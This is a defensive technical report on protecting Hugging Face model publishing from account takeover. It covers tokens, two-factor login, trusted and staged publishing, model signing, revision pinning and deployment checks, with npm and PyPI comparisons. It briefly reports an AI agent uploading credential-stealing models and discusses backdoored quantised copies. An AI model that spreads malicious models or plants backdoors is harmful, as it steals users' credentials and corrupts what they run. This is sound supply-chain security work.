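If a user allows remote code, a malicious model can also steal the npm and PyPI tokens on their machine, which the thief can then use to publish packages. According to ThreatRoundup, the credential-stealing models that an AI agent uploaded in November 2026 were designed to run their code before the library read any weights. A worm could in principle spread back and forth between packages and models, but nobody has reported one that does.

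Attackers already use Hugging Face to support attacks on npm. JFrog's *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* describes an npm package that posed as a simple logging tool. Its installation script downloaded malware from a Hugging Face repository. The malware recorded what victims typed and copied, then sent the data to the attacker's private datasets on the hub. The attack did not require a stolen publisher account. Using Hugging Face probably helped the attacker avoid notice, because many companies allow their developers' machines to exchange large files with it all day.

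A stolen token can still work after the registry removes the malicious package used to steal it. The attacker who hijacked LiteLLM in October used a key that the company had exposed more than four months earlier. A model publisher who installed a malicious package in the spring could therefore lose control of a model in the autumn, long after the registry removed the package.

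## How can hubs and publishers make takeover harder?

Hugging Face offers most of the account protections that large software sites have, but publishers must turn them on, and several are only for organisations on paid plans. Most of these controls make credentials harder to steal or less useful to a thief. A hub can also check updates, which helps when a thief has valid credentials.

### What does Hugging Face offer, and what does it require?

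Hugging Face makes two-factor login optional for individuals. According to its *Two-Factor Authentication (2FA)* documentation, users who turn it on enter a code from a phone app each time they log in, and again every 30 days. The documentation describes only these codes, which a phishing page can pass on to the real site. Users have asked for passkeys, which a fake site can't relay, and in December 2025 juhoinkinen asked a staff member in *Passkey authentication* to comment on them.

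Organisations on a paid plan can make two-factor login compulsory for their members, according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security*. The main controls compare as follows:

| Control | Who can use it | What it helps against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | Everyone; paid organisations can require it | Guessed, reused or stolen passwords | Stolen tokens and sessions, and pages that relay codes |
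| Single sign-on (members log in through their employer's system) | Paid organisations | Weak personal passwords, and logins that former staff still have | Malware on a current member's computer |
| Fine-grained tokens | Everyone | Wide damage from one leaked token | Changes to whatever the token covers |
| Organisation-wide token rules | Paid organisations | Members' all-purpose tokens | A stolen administrator login |
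| Resource groups (separate permissions for sets of repositories) | Paid organisations | One member's credentials opening every model | Administrators, and members of the affected group |
| Secret scanning | Runs automatically on uploads | Tokens that users upload to the hub by mistake | Tokens on other sites or on a developer's laptop |
| Audit logs | Paid organisations | Changes that would otherwise go unnoticed | The attack itself, since a log only records it |

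Secret scanning also misses some tokens on the hub, such as those that OpenAI's agents found in July 2026.

People who find someone else's Hugging Face token can now get it cancelled without waiting for its owner to act. In 2023, Lasso's researchers had to contact the owners of the tokens they found and wait for them to respond. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes a public address where anyone can report leaked tokens, many at a time. Hugging Face cancels each valid token and emails its owner. The reply is the same whether or not a token was valid, so an attacker can't use the service to test tokens.

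Account recovery could be a weak point. A user who has lost both their password and second factor can ask Hugging Face's support staff for help and prove their identity with an access token or SSH key. A thief might therefore try to use a stolen token to take over the whole account. Whether this would work depends on what else the staff check.

The changes that Hugging Face announced after the July 2026 intrusion mostly protect its own servers. It fixed the flaws in its dataset software, replaced credentials, tightened the rules on what its clusters may run, and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. It advised publishers to replace their tokens and review recent activity, but announced no new login requirement for them.

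Gu and colleagues found that ModelScope requires developers to build hosted apps on its official base images, while Hugging Face accepts any image. ModelScope's rule gives attackers fewer options for building a malicious app, but it doesn't protect a publisher whose password or token has been stolen.

### How much does a narrower token help?

Suppose a developer can change 40 of a company's models and five of their own. They accidentally publish a script containing their token, and nobody notices for 90 days. One way to measure the exposure is to multiply the number of repositories the token can change by the number of days it works:

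| Token in the script | Repositories | Time it works after the leak | Repository-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-purpose write token | 45 | 90 days | 4,050 |
| Token for one repository, valid for a week | 1 | At most 7 days | At most 7 |

The narrow token cuts exposure by a factor of at least 578. Much of the benefit comes from the time limit, because the token will have expired if an attacker finds the script in its second week.

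However, an attacker who finds the narrow token on the first day can still replace that one model. It may be the company's most popular model, and its users are no better off. The malicious files also stay in place after the token stops working.

Hugging Face's documentation gives the lifetime of a personal token as "until revoked", so the owner would have to enforce the one-week limit by deleting or refreshing the token each week. npm enforces a limit itself. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced a 90-day maximum for the tokens that publishers use in automated jobs, which previously could last indefinitely.

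Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* explains that a paid organisation can reject its members' all-purpose tokens and accept only fine-grained ones, or require an administrator to approve each token. The hub approves administrators' own tokens automatically, so a thief with an administrator's login can skip the review.

Administrators on the Enterprise plan can also revoke a member's token, but this only cuts off the token's access to their organisation. The token still works on the member's other repositories unless someone sends it to the public revocation service.

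### Should every member be able to change every model?

Jiang and colleagues criticised Hugging Face's organisation accounts in 2023 because any member with the write role could modify every model the organisation owned. This breaks the principle of least privilege, under which people get only the access their work requires. For example, an intern given the write role to upload test models could also replace the company's main model.

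The risk grows with the number of members who have write access. Suppose there are 50, and each has an independent 2% chance (an invented figure) of losing a credential in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If only four people can change the main model, the chance falls to about 8%. The gap would be large for any plausible value of the individual risk.

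Organisations that pay for resource groups and keep them up to date can largely prevent one stolen account from changing all their repositories. Administrators put related repositories in a group and choose who may change them. Hugging Face also has a contributor role, which lets members create repositories and change only the ones they created. A token can never do more than its owner's role allows, so reducing a member's role also restricts any old tokens they have forgotten about.

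Administrators can still change everything, so an organisation should have few of them. Groups also don't protect a model that belongs to one person's account, such as Kokoro.

### What did two-factor mandates change on PyPI and npm?

PyPI has required two-factor login since 1 January 2024, when it announced that users without it could no longer upload files or manage their projects. PyPI (2023) justified the rule by arguing that takeovers typically begin with a guessed or reused password, and that a second factor immediately removes this risk. The rule would have stopped an attack like the one on `eslint-scope`. It's hard to know how many takeovers it has prevented, because failed attempts are rarely reported.

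Attackers adapted to two-factor authentication by stealing the code along with the password. In July 2025, PyPI users received emails asking them to verify their address at `pypj.org`, a fake site that passed everything they typed to the real one. PyPI reported four stolen accounts. The attacker used one of them to publish two malicious releases of `num2words`, a package that converts numbers to words. After deleting the first release, the owner found a second one and an unfamiliar token, which the attacker had probably created. Recovering a stolen account therefore has to include revoking its tokens.

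A security key would have stopped the attack. Some old accounts with no second factor were also safer from it, because PyPI would have required the attacker to confirm the owner's email address and set up two-factor login before doing anything else. The confirmation email also led back to the genuine site. PyPI later added an email check to some logins that use codes. A talk at EuroPython (2026) covers this change and others.

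npm went through something similar. After the Shai-Hulud worm, GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* promised to replace one-time codes with security keys and passkeys and to limit publishing tokens to seven days. The maximum that npm introduced the next month was 90 days. In December 2025 it cancelled all its older "classic" tokens, but GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) explains that publishers could still create tokens that bypass two-factor login for automated jobs.

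The attacks continued, and *Rok po Shai-Hulud* (Heglas, 2026) describes them as a regular occurrence in the year after the worm. According to GitHub, attackers now concentrate on stealing secrets such as tokens, and often start by compromising an automated build job. The mandates blocked the easiest method, and attackers moved to methods that don't involve logging in.

Hugging Face would probably see the same pattern if it required two-factor login. The requirement would still be worthwhile, since passwords are the easiest credentials to steal in bulk. But a rule like PyPI's would not have protected Kokoro's account. The researchers controlled the owner's email address, so they could have confirmed the address and registered their own second factor.

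### How does trusted publishing work?

Trusted publishing removes the stored token from the build system. PyPI introduced it in April 2023, and RubyGems, crates.io, npm and NuGet followed. Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) announced it for models on 8 June 2026, five weeks before the hub disclosed the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* describes these steps:

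1. In the model's settings, the publisher records which build job may upload to it. For GitHub, this means naming the code repository and, preferably, the branch and the file that defines the job.
2. When the job runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token that describes the job.
3. The job sends this token to Hugging Face and names the model it wants to update.
4. Hugging Face checks the signature and compares the description with the publisher's settings. Every detail must match exactly.
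5. If it does, Hugging Face returns a new token that can change only that model and expires after 60 minutes.

In the earlier example, a leaked token of this kind would expose one repository for at most an hour, or about 0.04 repository-days. Hugging Face labels uploads made with such tokens as coming from a system user and includes a reference to their origin. If a build job has made every previous update to a model, an upload from a personal account should raise suspicion.

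Many laboratories upload models from their own computing clusters instead of GitHub. Hugging Face allows this if the laboratory has a system that issues identity tokens in the standard OpenID Connect format. npm currently accepts jobs only from cloud services on its list.

Trusted publishing doesn't help if the attacker controls the build job. PyPI warns that a weakness in the job can be equivalent to a stolen credential. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript tools, in about six minutes. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-45321*, the attacker used a misconfigured job and a tampered cache to get code into the build system, then read the identity token from its memory, all without changing the publishing job's instructions. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026)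 reported another hijacked package whose record of origin was valid.

The settings can also go out of date. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports on packages set to accept releases from GitHub repositories whose names someone else could claim. This is a form of namespace reuse in which the old name is in a publisher's settings instead of a user's code. npm now cancels a new trusted publisher setting unless a successful release uses it within two days. That first release ties the setting to the repository's permanent identity, so someone who later claims the name can't use it.

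Hugging Face's example identifies the GitHub repository by name, and its documentation mentions no similar deadline. A model publisher who renames or abandons a code repository should therefore remove that repository from the model's settings.

Anyone with the write role on a model can add a trusted publisher to it. Someone who steals a member's login could add their own build job as a trusted publisher and keep publishing after the member changes the password and deletes every token. Hugging Face logs these additions, and a publisher recovering from a takeover needs to check for them.

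### Could the hub check the update as well as the account?

In May 2026 npm introduced staged publishing, which holds a new release in a queue until a maintainer approves it. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends that a build job submit the release and a maintainer approve it from a trusted device. Approval requires a second factor, which the build job's credentials can't supply.

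This would have made TanStack's build system much less useful to the attacker, who could only have added to the queue. It would also be a better check than LiteLLM's, which accepted a stolen token as approval.

The approver of a model update couldn't read millions of changed weights, but they could confirm that the team meant to release something that day. Hugging Face has pull requests, which a second person can review, but anyone with write permission can normally skip them and change `main` directly. A hub could let publishers turn off direct changes for their most popular models. A person who publishes alone could approve their own updates with a security key; many npm maintainers must also approve theirs.

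Approval doesn't work if maintainers approve packages without checking them. npm lets maintainers approve up to 100 packages with one second-factor check, which is convenient for large projects but makes an unexpected package easier to overlook. InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026) quotes a security researcher who wants every npm publisher to turn on staged publishing immediately, and a sceptic who calls it a "band aid". Others pointed out that it only helps if maintainers use it. npm has since made staging the default for new trusted publishers, though they can still publish directly.

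The hub could also accept a new revision immediately but wait 24 hours before serving it to programs that request `main`. Researchers who wanted it sooner could request its commit hash. In the earlier example, a malicious update that someone discovers after six hours is loaded 2,250 times. With the delay, no program that requests `main` would load it.

This assumes that someone would still discover it in six hours, even though hardly anyone had used it. A delay suits npm because security companies scan new packages quickly, but for changed weights it would depend mainly on the publisher noticing the change. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports a similar disagreement among software developers about whether delays or signatures are the better defence. A delay also holds back urgent fixes, and attackers would try to exploit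 any exception made for those fixes.

The hub should therefore tell people about the pending change. In a case like Kokoro, an email to the account's owner would go to the attacker. Notices to the model's followers, or to companies that include it in their products, would be harder to intercept. People would learn to ignore frequent notices, so the hub could limit them to unusual events, such as new weights after a year without changes.

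Checking for expired email domains would deal with the Kokoro problem more directly. PyPI introduced such a check in 2025. When a domain lapses, PyPI stops treating addresses there as verified and won't send them password resets. Honest owners who let a domain lapse may have trouble getting back in, unless they have added a second address. This seems a minor drawback, and Hugging Face already has the addresses it would need to check.

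### Would stricter rules burden volunteers and slow research?

Mandatory two-factor login would meet some resistance from publishers. When PyPI announced the requirement for its most downloaded projects in 2022, one developer removed and republished his code so that the project would lose its "critical" status. SoS-VO's *PyPI Mandates 2FA for Critical Projects, Developer Pushes Back* also reports that PyPI offered the affected maintainers free security keys. This addressed the complaint about cost, but not the objection that volunteers who give away software shouldn't have to take on extra duties.

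Some maintainers dislike the extra work but accept it. Socket quotes Samuel Attard, who helps maintain Electron, a tool for building desktop apps. He expected npm's new rules to be "quite annoying" because his project had more than 50 packages to move to trusted publishing, but he supported the change and had already planned to make it. Most of the work is in the initial setup, after which publishers no longer have to store and replace tokens.

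Hugging Face's head of public policy fears that repeated attacks could force open-source AI platforms to restrict access, according to Loupia (2026) in *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*. Anyone can download most models from Hugging Face without an account. Stricter publishing rules wouldn't change that, and they might reduce the pressure to restrict downloads.

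Hugging Face could spare most uploaders, such as students sharing their first model, by applying the strictest rules only to publishers of popular models. A few publishers receive most downloads, so requiring two-factor authentication and approvals for a few hundred accounts would cover most use of the hub. Hugging Face would also have to give these publishers free access to some of the controls it now sells, because many are individuals or unpaid groups.

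Rules that apply at login don't affect owners who never log in. The hub could block new uploads to their accounts after a year of inactivity until the owner passes an extra identity check that doesn't rely on email alone. Inactive publishers wouldn't have to do anything until they wanted to publish again, and existing users could still download their models.

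## Would signing models expose an update the publisher did not make?

Signing would expose such an update if the attacker can't sign as the publisher and users check that the update carries the publisher's own signature. A signature lets users check who released a model without relying on the hub account it came from. But few publishers on Hugging Face have signed their models, and the software that runs models rarely checks signatures.

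### What a signature proves

A signer keeps a private key secret and shares a linked public key. To sign a file, a program hashes the file and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the file. If the file changes, the check fails, and only someone with the private key can make a new signature that passes.

A valid signature shows that whoever holds the private key signed exactly these files, but not that the files are safe. It also doesn't show who holds the key, so users need another way to know that a public key belongs to the publisher.

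### Signed commits on Hugging Face

Git controls who can upload to a repository, but not whose name appears on a commit. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* points out that anyone can make a commit under the name and email address of Elon Musk. Publishers can prove that a commit is theirs by signing it with GPG, a widely used signing program:

1. The publisher creates a pair of keys on their own computer, using the same email address as their Hugging Face account.
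2. They add the public key to the account's settings.
3. They sign each commit with the private key and upload it.
4. Hugging Face checks the signature against the keys on the account. If it matches, the commit gets a "Verified" label. If the hub can't confirm the signature, the label is "Unverified". An unsigned commit has no label.

An unsigned commit can still change the model. GitHub lets a repository's administrators block commits without a verified signature, according to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*. Hugging Face's instructions do not mention such an option.

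Users also have to trust that Hugging Face's label is correct. In the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user asked where to find other people's public keys and was told that the hub had no such feature. Git's own check on a user's computer can therefore give a different result from the website. Someone who relies on the label won't notice if an account starts signing with a different key.

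### Signing a whole model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a separate scheme for signing complete models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the publisher runs a tool that hashes every file in the model's folder and signs a list of the hashes. The tool saves the result as a separate file, so the model doesn't change. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, this file holds both the list and its signature, so users don't have to keep track of two files.

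To check the model, a user downloads it with the signature file and tells the tool whose signature to expect. The tool confirms that this signer signed the list of file hashes, then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the list. If an attacker has changed even one setting in a listed file, the check fails.

Publishers can sign with an ordinary private key, or with a certificate, which links a public key to a named owner. They can also use Sigstore, a signing service that removes the need to store a key for years. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a temporary key to the publisher's identity and expires within minutes. A public log records the signature.

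The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the person checking the model to supply both the signer's identity and the identity provider. The tool can't determine who should have signed the model.

### Which attackers would be exposed?

The two schemes give different results against four kinds of attacker. The last column assumes that the user insists on a signature and already knows the right signer:

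| What the attacker has | Signed commits | OpenSSF signature |
|---|---|---|
| Only a write token for the hub | The commit lacks the publisher's signature, but the hub accepts it | The check fails |
| The full hub account | The attacker adds a key and gets a "Verified" label | The check fails, unless the attacker can also sign as the publisher |
| The publisher's signing identity or build system | The commit can pass as genuine | The check passes |
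| A deleted publisher name, registered again | The new owner adds a key and gets a "Verified" label | The check fails |

Someone who finds a publisher's write token in public code doesn't get the private key on the publisher's computer. Their unsigned commit would look unusual if the publisher had signed every earlier one, but somebody would have to check the history. On some sites, even a valid signature may not mean that the publisher made the commit. GitHub, for example, automatically signs commits that people make through its website, so an intruder logged in as the publisher would get that signature too.

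With the OpenSSF scheme, the attacker can delete the signature file or replace it with their own. Kliukovkin argues that software should refuse to start a model if the signature is missing or the check can't finish. An attacker can also put back an old version that the publisher really did sign, perhaps one with a known flaw, or substitute a different model from the same publisher. Both would pass a check that covers only the signer's identity. Kliukovkin proposes checking the model's name and version as well, though he leaves open how to make sure a signed version is recent.

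An attacker who can log in to the publisher's account can easily add a signing key to it. The key's email address must match the account's, but the attacker can enter that address when creating the key. The researchers who took over Kokoro's account could probably have obtained a "Verified" label this way.

The researchers could not have copied an OpenSSF signing key from the owner's computer. But if the owner had signed through Sigstore with an email address at the expired domain, they might also have been able to log in to the identity provider. A publisher's signing identity should therefore not depend on the email address that can reset the hub password.

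If attackers take over the publisher's signing identity or build system, no signature check will expose the malicious update, because the signature is genuine. This happened in the second LiteLLM attack, in October 2026, but not in the first, when the attackers uploaded directly to PyPI. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a system for checking models that assumes signers are secure.

Publishers can watch Sigstore's public log for signatures they didn't make, which gives them some chance of noticing the theft. Signing with a stolen ordinary key leaves no such record. If the attacker controls the build system, the log entry will look like any other release, and the publisher has to notice that no release was due.

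Someone who registers a publisher's deleted name can sign models, but not as the old publisher. Users who recorded the old signer would get an error instead of the new owner's files. They would also get an error if a company bought the publisher and began signing the genuine model under its own identity. If such errors are common, users may learn to accept a new signer without asking why it changed.

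Some signing identities contain names that can be reused. For example, a build job's identity can include the name of a GitHub repository. If the publisher gives up that name as well, whoever registers it may be able to produce signatures that appear valid.

### How would users know which signer to expect?

Users need to learn how to check the publisher's signature before the attack, from a place the attacker can't edit. The model card is a poor choice, because anyone who can replace the model can also replace the instructions for checking it.

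NVIDIA signs models in NGC, its own model catalogue, and publishes the certificate for checking them at an NGC web address. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that other sites can also host the signed models. Someone who took over an account on one of those sites couldn't change the certificate on NGC. But an intruder who controlled NGC might be able to replace both the models and the certificate, and only users who had saved the old certificate would notice.

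One of NVIDIA's examples of a signed model is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA released this copy. Users would need a signature from Meta or a trustworthy record of the original hashes to check whether the weights match Meta's release.

Individual publishers may have no company website where they can announce a key. Loading software could remember who signed a model when the user first loaded it and warn the user if the signer changes, as SSH does with the keys of machines it connects to. The warning would protect existing users of a model like Kokoro, but not someone who first downloaded it during an attack.

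### How many publishers sign their models?

In the most recent count, from August 2022, Jiang and colleagues found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories (0.21%). Only two organisations with a verified badge had any signed commits.

Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, compared signing on Hugging Face with three other sites. These are their figures for 2023:

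| Site | What publishers sign | Share signed | Share of signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Container images | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Python packages | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Commits | 0.1% | 23.9% |

In Hugging Face repositories with at least five commits, about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits were signed, and 296 of those had valid signatures. The researchers couldn't find out why the others failed because Hugging Face declined to give them the public keys.

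So many signatures failed verification on Hugging Face that an "Unverified" label was weak evidence of an attack. Honest publishers must have caused most of the failures, for example by signing with a key they had never added to their account. On Maven Central and PyPI, where the researchers could see the causes, problems with public keys accounted for over 99% of failures.

Maven Central is the only one of the four that requires signatures, which almost certainly explains its lead. Docker Hub does best on validity because its signing tool won't upload a bad signature. The researchers saw no discernible change in signing after major attacks, even the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which hackers reached thousands of organisations through a software update.

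Publishers tend to keep signing once they have started. Outside Maven Central, a package with one signature was about 40 times as likely as the average package to have its later releases signed. Some of that difference must arise because publishers who choose to sign at all are already more inclined to keep doing it. Still, the comparison suggests Hugging Face would get more signatures by requiring them from popular publishers and building signing into its upload tools than by warning people about attacks.

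Nobody appears to have published a newer count for Hugging Face. The older ones came before OpenSSF announced version 1.0 of its tool in April 2025, so they can't show how many publishers now use it.

NVIDIA is the clearest example of model signing being adopted. It reports that it has signed all the models it publishes in NGC since March 2025, but a separate NVIDIA security document describes complete coverage as an eventual goal. That document may be older, or it may also cover other companies' models in the catalogue.

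### Signatures on quantised copies

Many people who run a language model on their own computer use a quantised copy. Quantising changes the files, so the original publisher's signature no longer matches.

Whoever makes the copy can sign it. The signature would help users detect a takeover of the copy maker's account, but it wouldn't show that the copy is faithful to the original. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest copy maker can add a backdoor and still produce a valid signature.

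One way to test a quantised copy is to quantise the original again and see whether the files are identical. Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 of which contained GGUF weights. None of the 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the process. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, but all 198 lacked details of the software build used.

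These details matter because computers round numbers in slightly different ways. Some builds combine a multiplication and an addition into one step, which can change the last digit of the result and so the stored weights. Two honest people can therefore start with the same model and produce different files.

Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. Using only the model cards, they matched none of the four files in a popular 4-bit format. After they added two missing details, the rounding behaviour of the build and the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on an ordinary PC processor.

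So the problem looks fixable for recent models if copy makers record more. Liu and Tsai propose that copy makers sign a list of everything that went into the copy, so that anyone can repeat the work. A setting that makes the rounding consistent had no measurable effect on quality in their test. But a perfect match shows only that the copy is faithful to the original, so if an attacker had already tampered with the original, the copy would reproduce the tampering.

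### Files outside the signature

If a publisher signs only the weights, an attacker can edit any other file without failing the signature check. Arif and colleagues tested this with their attack on wrapper scripts and settings files. When a signature covered the model but not those files, the altered output still got through 75–82% of the time, depending on the model. Signing the scripts and settings too would block the attack, because any edit to them would make the check fail.

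The OpenSSF scheme can cover all of these files and the chat template. A signature on a GGUF file covers the template inside it. But the signed list doesn't include anything a program fetches from elsewhere. If a model's settings refer to Python code in another repository, someone who takes over that repository can change the code without invalidating the model's signature.

### Who checks, and how long does it take?

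Usually, a model's signature is checked only if the user decides to check it. NVIDIA's software for running models automatically compares downloaded files with their expected checksums, which are short values computed from the files' contents. But according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, users check the signature themselves, in a separate step. A checksum can detect a damaged download, but it detects a malicious one only if the attacker couldn't also change the expected value.

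Kliukovkin found the same gap in KServe, a platform for running models on many servers. He proposed having the helper container that downloads a model also check its signature, and stop the service from starting if the check fails. The proposal was still under review when he described it in July 2026. An existing add-on can check models on services that operators have marked for it, but it doesn't control the download.

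His proposal also has a mode that only warns operators when a check fails, so they have time to add signatures to models they already use. He stresses that this mode offers no protection, since the service still runs the suspicious model. In the strict mode, an attacker who can delete a signature can keep a service from starting. Kliukovkin accepts this drawback, and a service that fails to start does seem better than one that runs the attacker's files.

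Checking a large model takes time because the computer has to hash every byte. In Kliukovkin's tests, downloading 140 GB took about 37 minutes. Hashing the files afterwards added 53%, or almost 20 minutes, because the computer had to read them from disk again. Hashing them during the download added less than 0.1%. These tests didn't include the signature check, which takes no longer for a large model than for a small one.

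A check during the download won't catch someone who later changes the files on the user's disk. Gan and Ghodsi therefore want to check a model every time it loads. On an ordinary processor, hashing GPT2-XL, a fairly small language model by current standards, took up to 26 seconds. Their system, Sentry, hashes the weights on the graphics card instead. It splits them into small blocks, hashes many blocks at once and combines the results, which made hashing up to 269 times faster.

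Sentry hashes the weights after they reach the graphics card's memory, so scripts, settings and templates would need their own check. These files are so small that hashing them takes almost no time. For most users, then, speed is not a good reason to skip verification. They will have more trouble finding a signed model and knowing who should have signed it.

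## What can downstream users do before and after a malicious update?

Downstream users can decide when to accept changes to a model, though they can't stop someone from taking over the publisher's account. The simplest way to control changes is to pin the model to an exact commit. Other measures limit the damage if a user downloads a malicious revision anyway.

### Pinning a model to one commit

Hugging Face's *Loading models* uses an image-recognition model as its example. This line loads the newest version:

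`AutoModelForImageClassification.from_pretrained("sgugger/custom-resnet50d", trust_remote_code=True)`

Adding one setting pins it:

`AutoModelForImageClassification.from_pretrained("sgugger/custom-resnet50d", trust_remote_code=True, revision="ed94a7c6247d8aedce4647f00f20de6875b5b292")`

According to Hugging Face's *Auto Classes*, `revision` also accepts a branch or a tag, but an attacker can move either, even a tag like `v1.0.0` that looks fixed. Only a commit hash protects against a takeover. Users need the full hash, because Hugging Face's download function doesn't accept the seven-character short form.

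Teams can use Bandit's rule B615 to automatically flag Python code that loads a model without a revision, or with a branch or tag instead of a commit hash. The rule doesn't check whether the chosen commit is safe.

Users who pin a model miss the publisher's genuine fixes, such as a corrected chat template. This usually matters less than it would for a software package, because an old package may contain flaws that attackers have since learnt to exploit, while old weights in a safetensors file still behave as they did when released.

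Most of the work is reviewing each new revision. A team that uses 20 models, each updated four times a year, would spend 160 hours a year on reviews if each review took two hours. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025), a summary of a meeting of 12 software security practitioners from nine companies, describes "patch fatigue" among developers who already struggle to keep up with fixes to ordinary packages. If model updates are added to that workload, some reviewers will approve them without looking.

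A team can skip updates it doesn't need. For the rest, *LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends requiring someone to approve each new version (change control) and recording the exact version with the other details of every run.

### What pinning misses

Pinning a commit doesn't help if that commit is already malicious. A team adopting a model can reduce this risk by choosing a commit that is at least a few weeks old, since other people have had time to notice a problem.

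A pin on one repository may not cover Python code that the model fetches from another. `transformers` has a separate setting for that code, `code_revision`, which also defaults to `main`. vLLM, a program for serving language models, has separate settings for the code and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads. According to Red Hat's documentation, each uses the default version if the user leaves it out. The tokenizer's files often include the chat template, so an unpinned tokenizer could bring in an altered template. Setting all of these explicitly is safest.

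A team that pins every model in its own code can still receive an unpinned one through a tool it has installed. Such models can be hard to spot. Nguyen and colleagues found programs in which a helper function downloads the model and passes on only a file path, so the line that loads the model doesn't show its name. If the team blocks production machines from contacting the hub, a tool that tries to fetch its own model will fail, and the team will discover the attempt.

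### Internal copies and waiting periods

Machines that can't contact the hub need another source of models. Unit 42 recommends that companies scan and check models for sensitive or production systems, then copy them to storage they control. The company can then keep using a model even if an attacker deletes the original repository, which a pin alone doesn't guarantee. It can also withdraw a bad model from one place. But if a malicious revision passes the checks, every machine may receive it, and the publisher's repair won't reach the internal copy.

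One participant's company in the meeting that Rahman and colleagues describe already vets a software package the first time a developer requests it and gives later developers the stored copy. It also rescans packages in use, which can catch malware that the scanners didn't recognise at first.

A company can wait until a new revision has been public for several days before adopting it. A seven-day wait would have outlasted five of the six package attacks whose duration is known, all except the attack on `ctx`. Waiting is likely to work less well for models, because altered weights are harder to notice than altered code, and it offers almost no protection against a backdoor that nobody discovers.

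A waiting period has the same drawbacks as a delay imposed by the hub: fewer people use an update early enough to notice a problem, and urgent fixes can be held back. Having fewer early users matters little at present, because most projects don't pin their models. But companies should be especially careful about long waits for updates to the loading libraries, since a delay can leave a known flaw unpatched.

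### Limiting what a malicious revision can do

If an attacker replaces a safetensors file with a pickle file, Hugging Face's `from_pretrained` function may load it. Setting `use_safetensors=True` makes the function refuse.

Many developers do not use such protections. Nguyen and colleagues identified 533 places where a program would load a flagged pickle file unsafely. In 261 of them, the developer omitted or disabled an available safeguard. The other 272 used functions that the study lists as having no such safeguard, including `pipeline` in `transformers`. Some of the 261 may be safer than they look, because recent versions of PyTorch restrict pickle files by default.

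Hugging Face advises users to permit remote code only for trusted repositories whose code they have read. That advice works only if users also pin the revision they read, because anyone who controls the publisher's account can change the code later.

A team can also download a model on one machine and load it on another that has no secrets and no access to outside networks. Any code hidden in the model would still run, but it would have no tokens to steal and no easy way to send data out. A machine that loads only public models usually doesn't need a Hugging Face token.

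Isolation doesn't correct a model's wrong answers. It is also harder to apply to AI agents, which often need network access and credentials. The best a team can do is give each agent only the credentials its task requires.

### Checks when a model is deployed

Rules about pinning are easy to forget, so some companies will want software to enforce them. Kliukovkin's proposal for KServe includes a check that doesn't need the publisher's signature. The operator records an expected digest, a hash of all the model's files, in the service's configuration. The helper that downloads the model computes the digest of the files it received, and the service starts only if the two match.

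Pinning a commit relies on the hub or mirror to send the right files for that commit, while checking a digest would also reveal tampering by an intruder in the hub. But, like a signature check during the download, a digest check can't catch changes made to the files after the download. Kliukovkin also acknowledges that the design doesn't yet handle Hugging Face addresses with movable revisions well.

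Operators who don't want to wait for this feature can put the model in a container image. The image's address appears in the pod's configuration, so Kubernetes tools can check its digest before the pod starts, although they currently need extra setup to check images that contain only a model. In Kliukovkin's tests, the first start took 76 minutes for a 140 GB model, compared with 39 minutes for a download from online storage.

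Some companies at the 2024 meeting rebuild every container from scratch about once a month. This removes an old malicious copy only if the build specifies a clean commit.

### Three teams and a six-hour attack

Suppose a popular model is at commit A when an attacker changes its Python code and weights in commit B, at 09:00 on a Tuesday. The publisher restores the files in commit C at 15:00 and announces the takeover that evening.

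The first team loads `main` and permits remote code. Its service runs 12 copies of the model, four of which start during the attack to handle extra traffic. Those four load B, whose code steals the credentials on their servers. After 15:00, any new copy loads C, but the four running copies still have B in memory. Two of them shut down that evening when traffic falls, and their disks are deleted. A colleague who fine-tuned the model at noon also produced a new model based on B.

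The second team has pinned A, so every copy it starts that day loads A. The team has nothing to repair unless someone tried the newest revision on a laptop. If the team had instead moved its pin to B at noon after a hasty review, its new copies would keep loading B even after the publisher restored the files.

The third team uses an internal copy with a seven-day wait, so its machines also load A throughout the attack. They would have done so even if the attacker had deleted the repository. But if the team's system copies `main` as it was seven days earlier, it will serve B from 09:00 to 15:00 the next Tuesday, unless someone removes B first.

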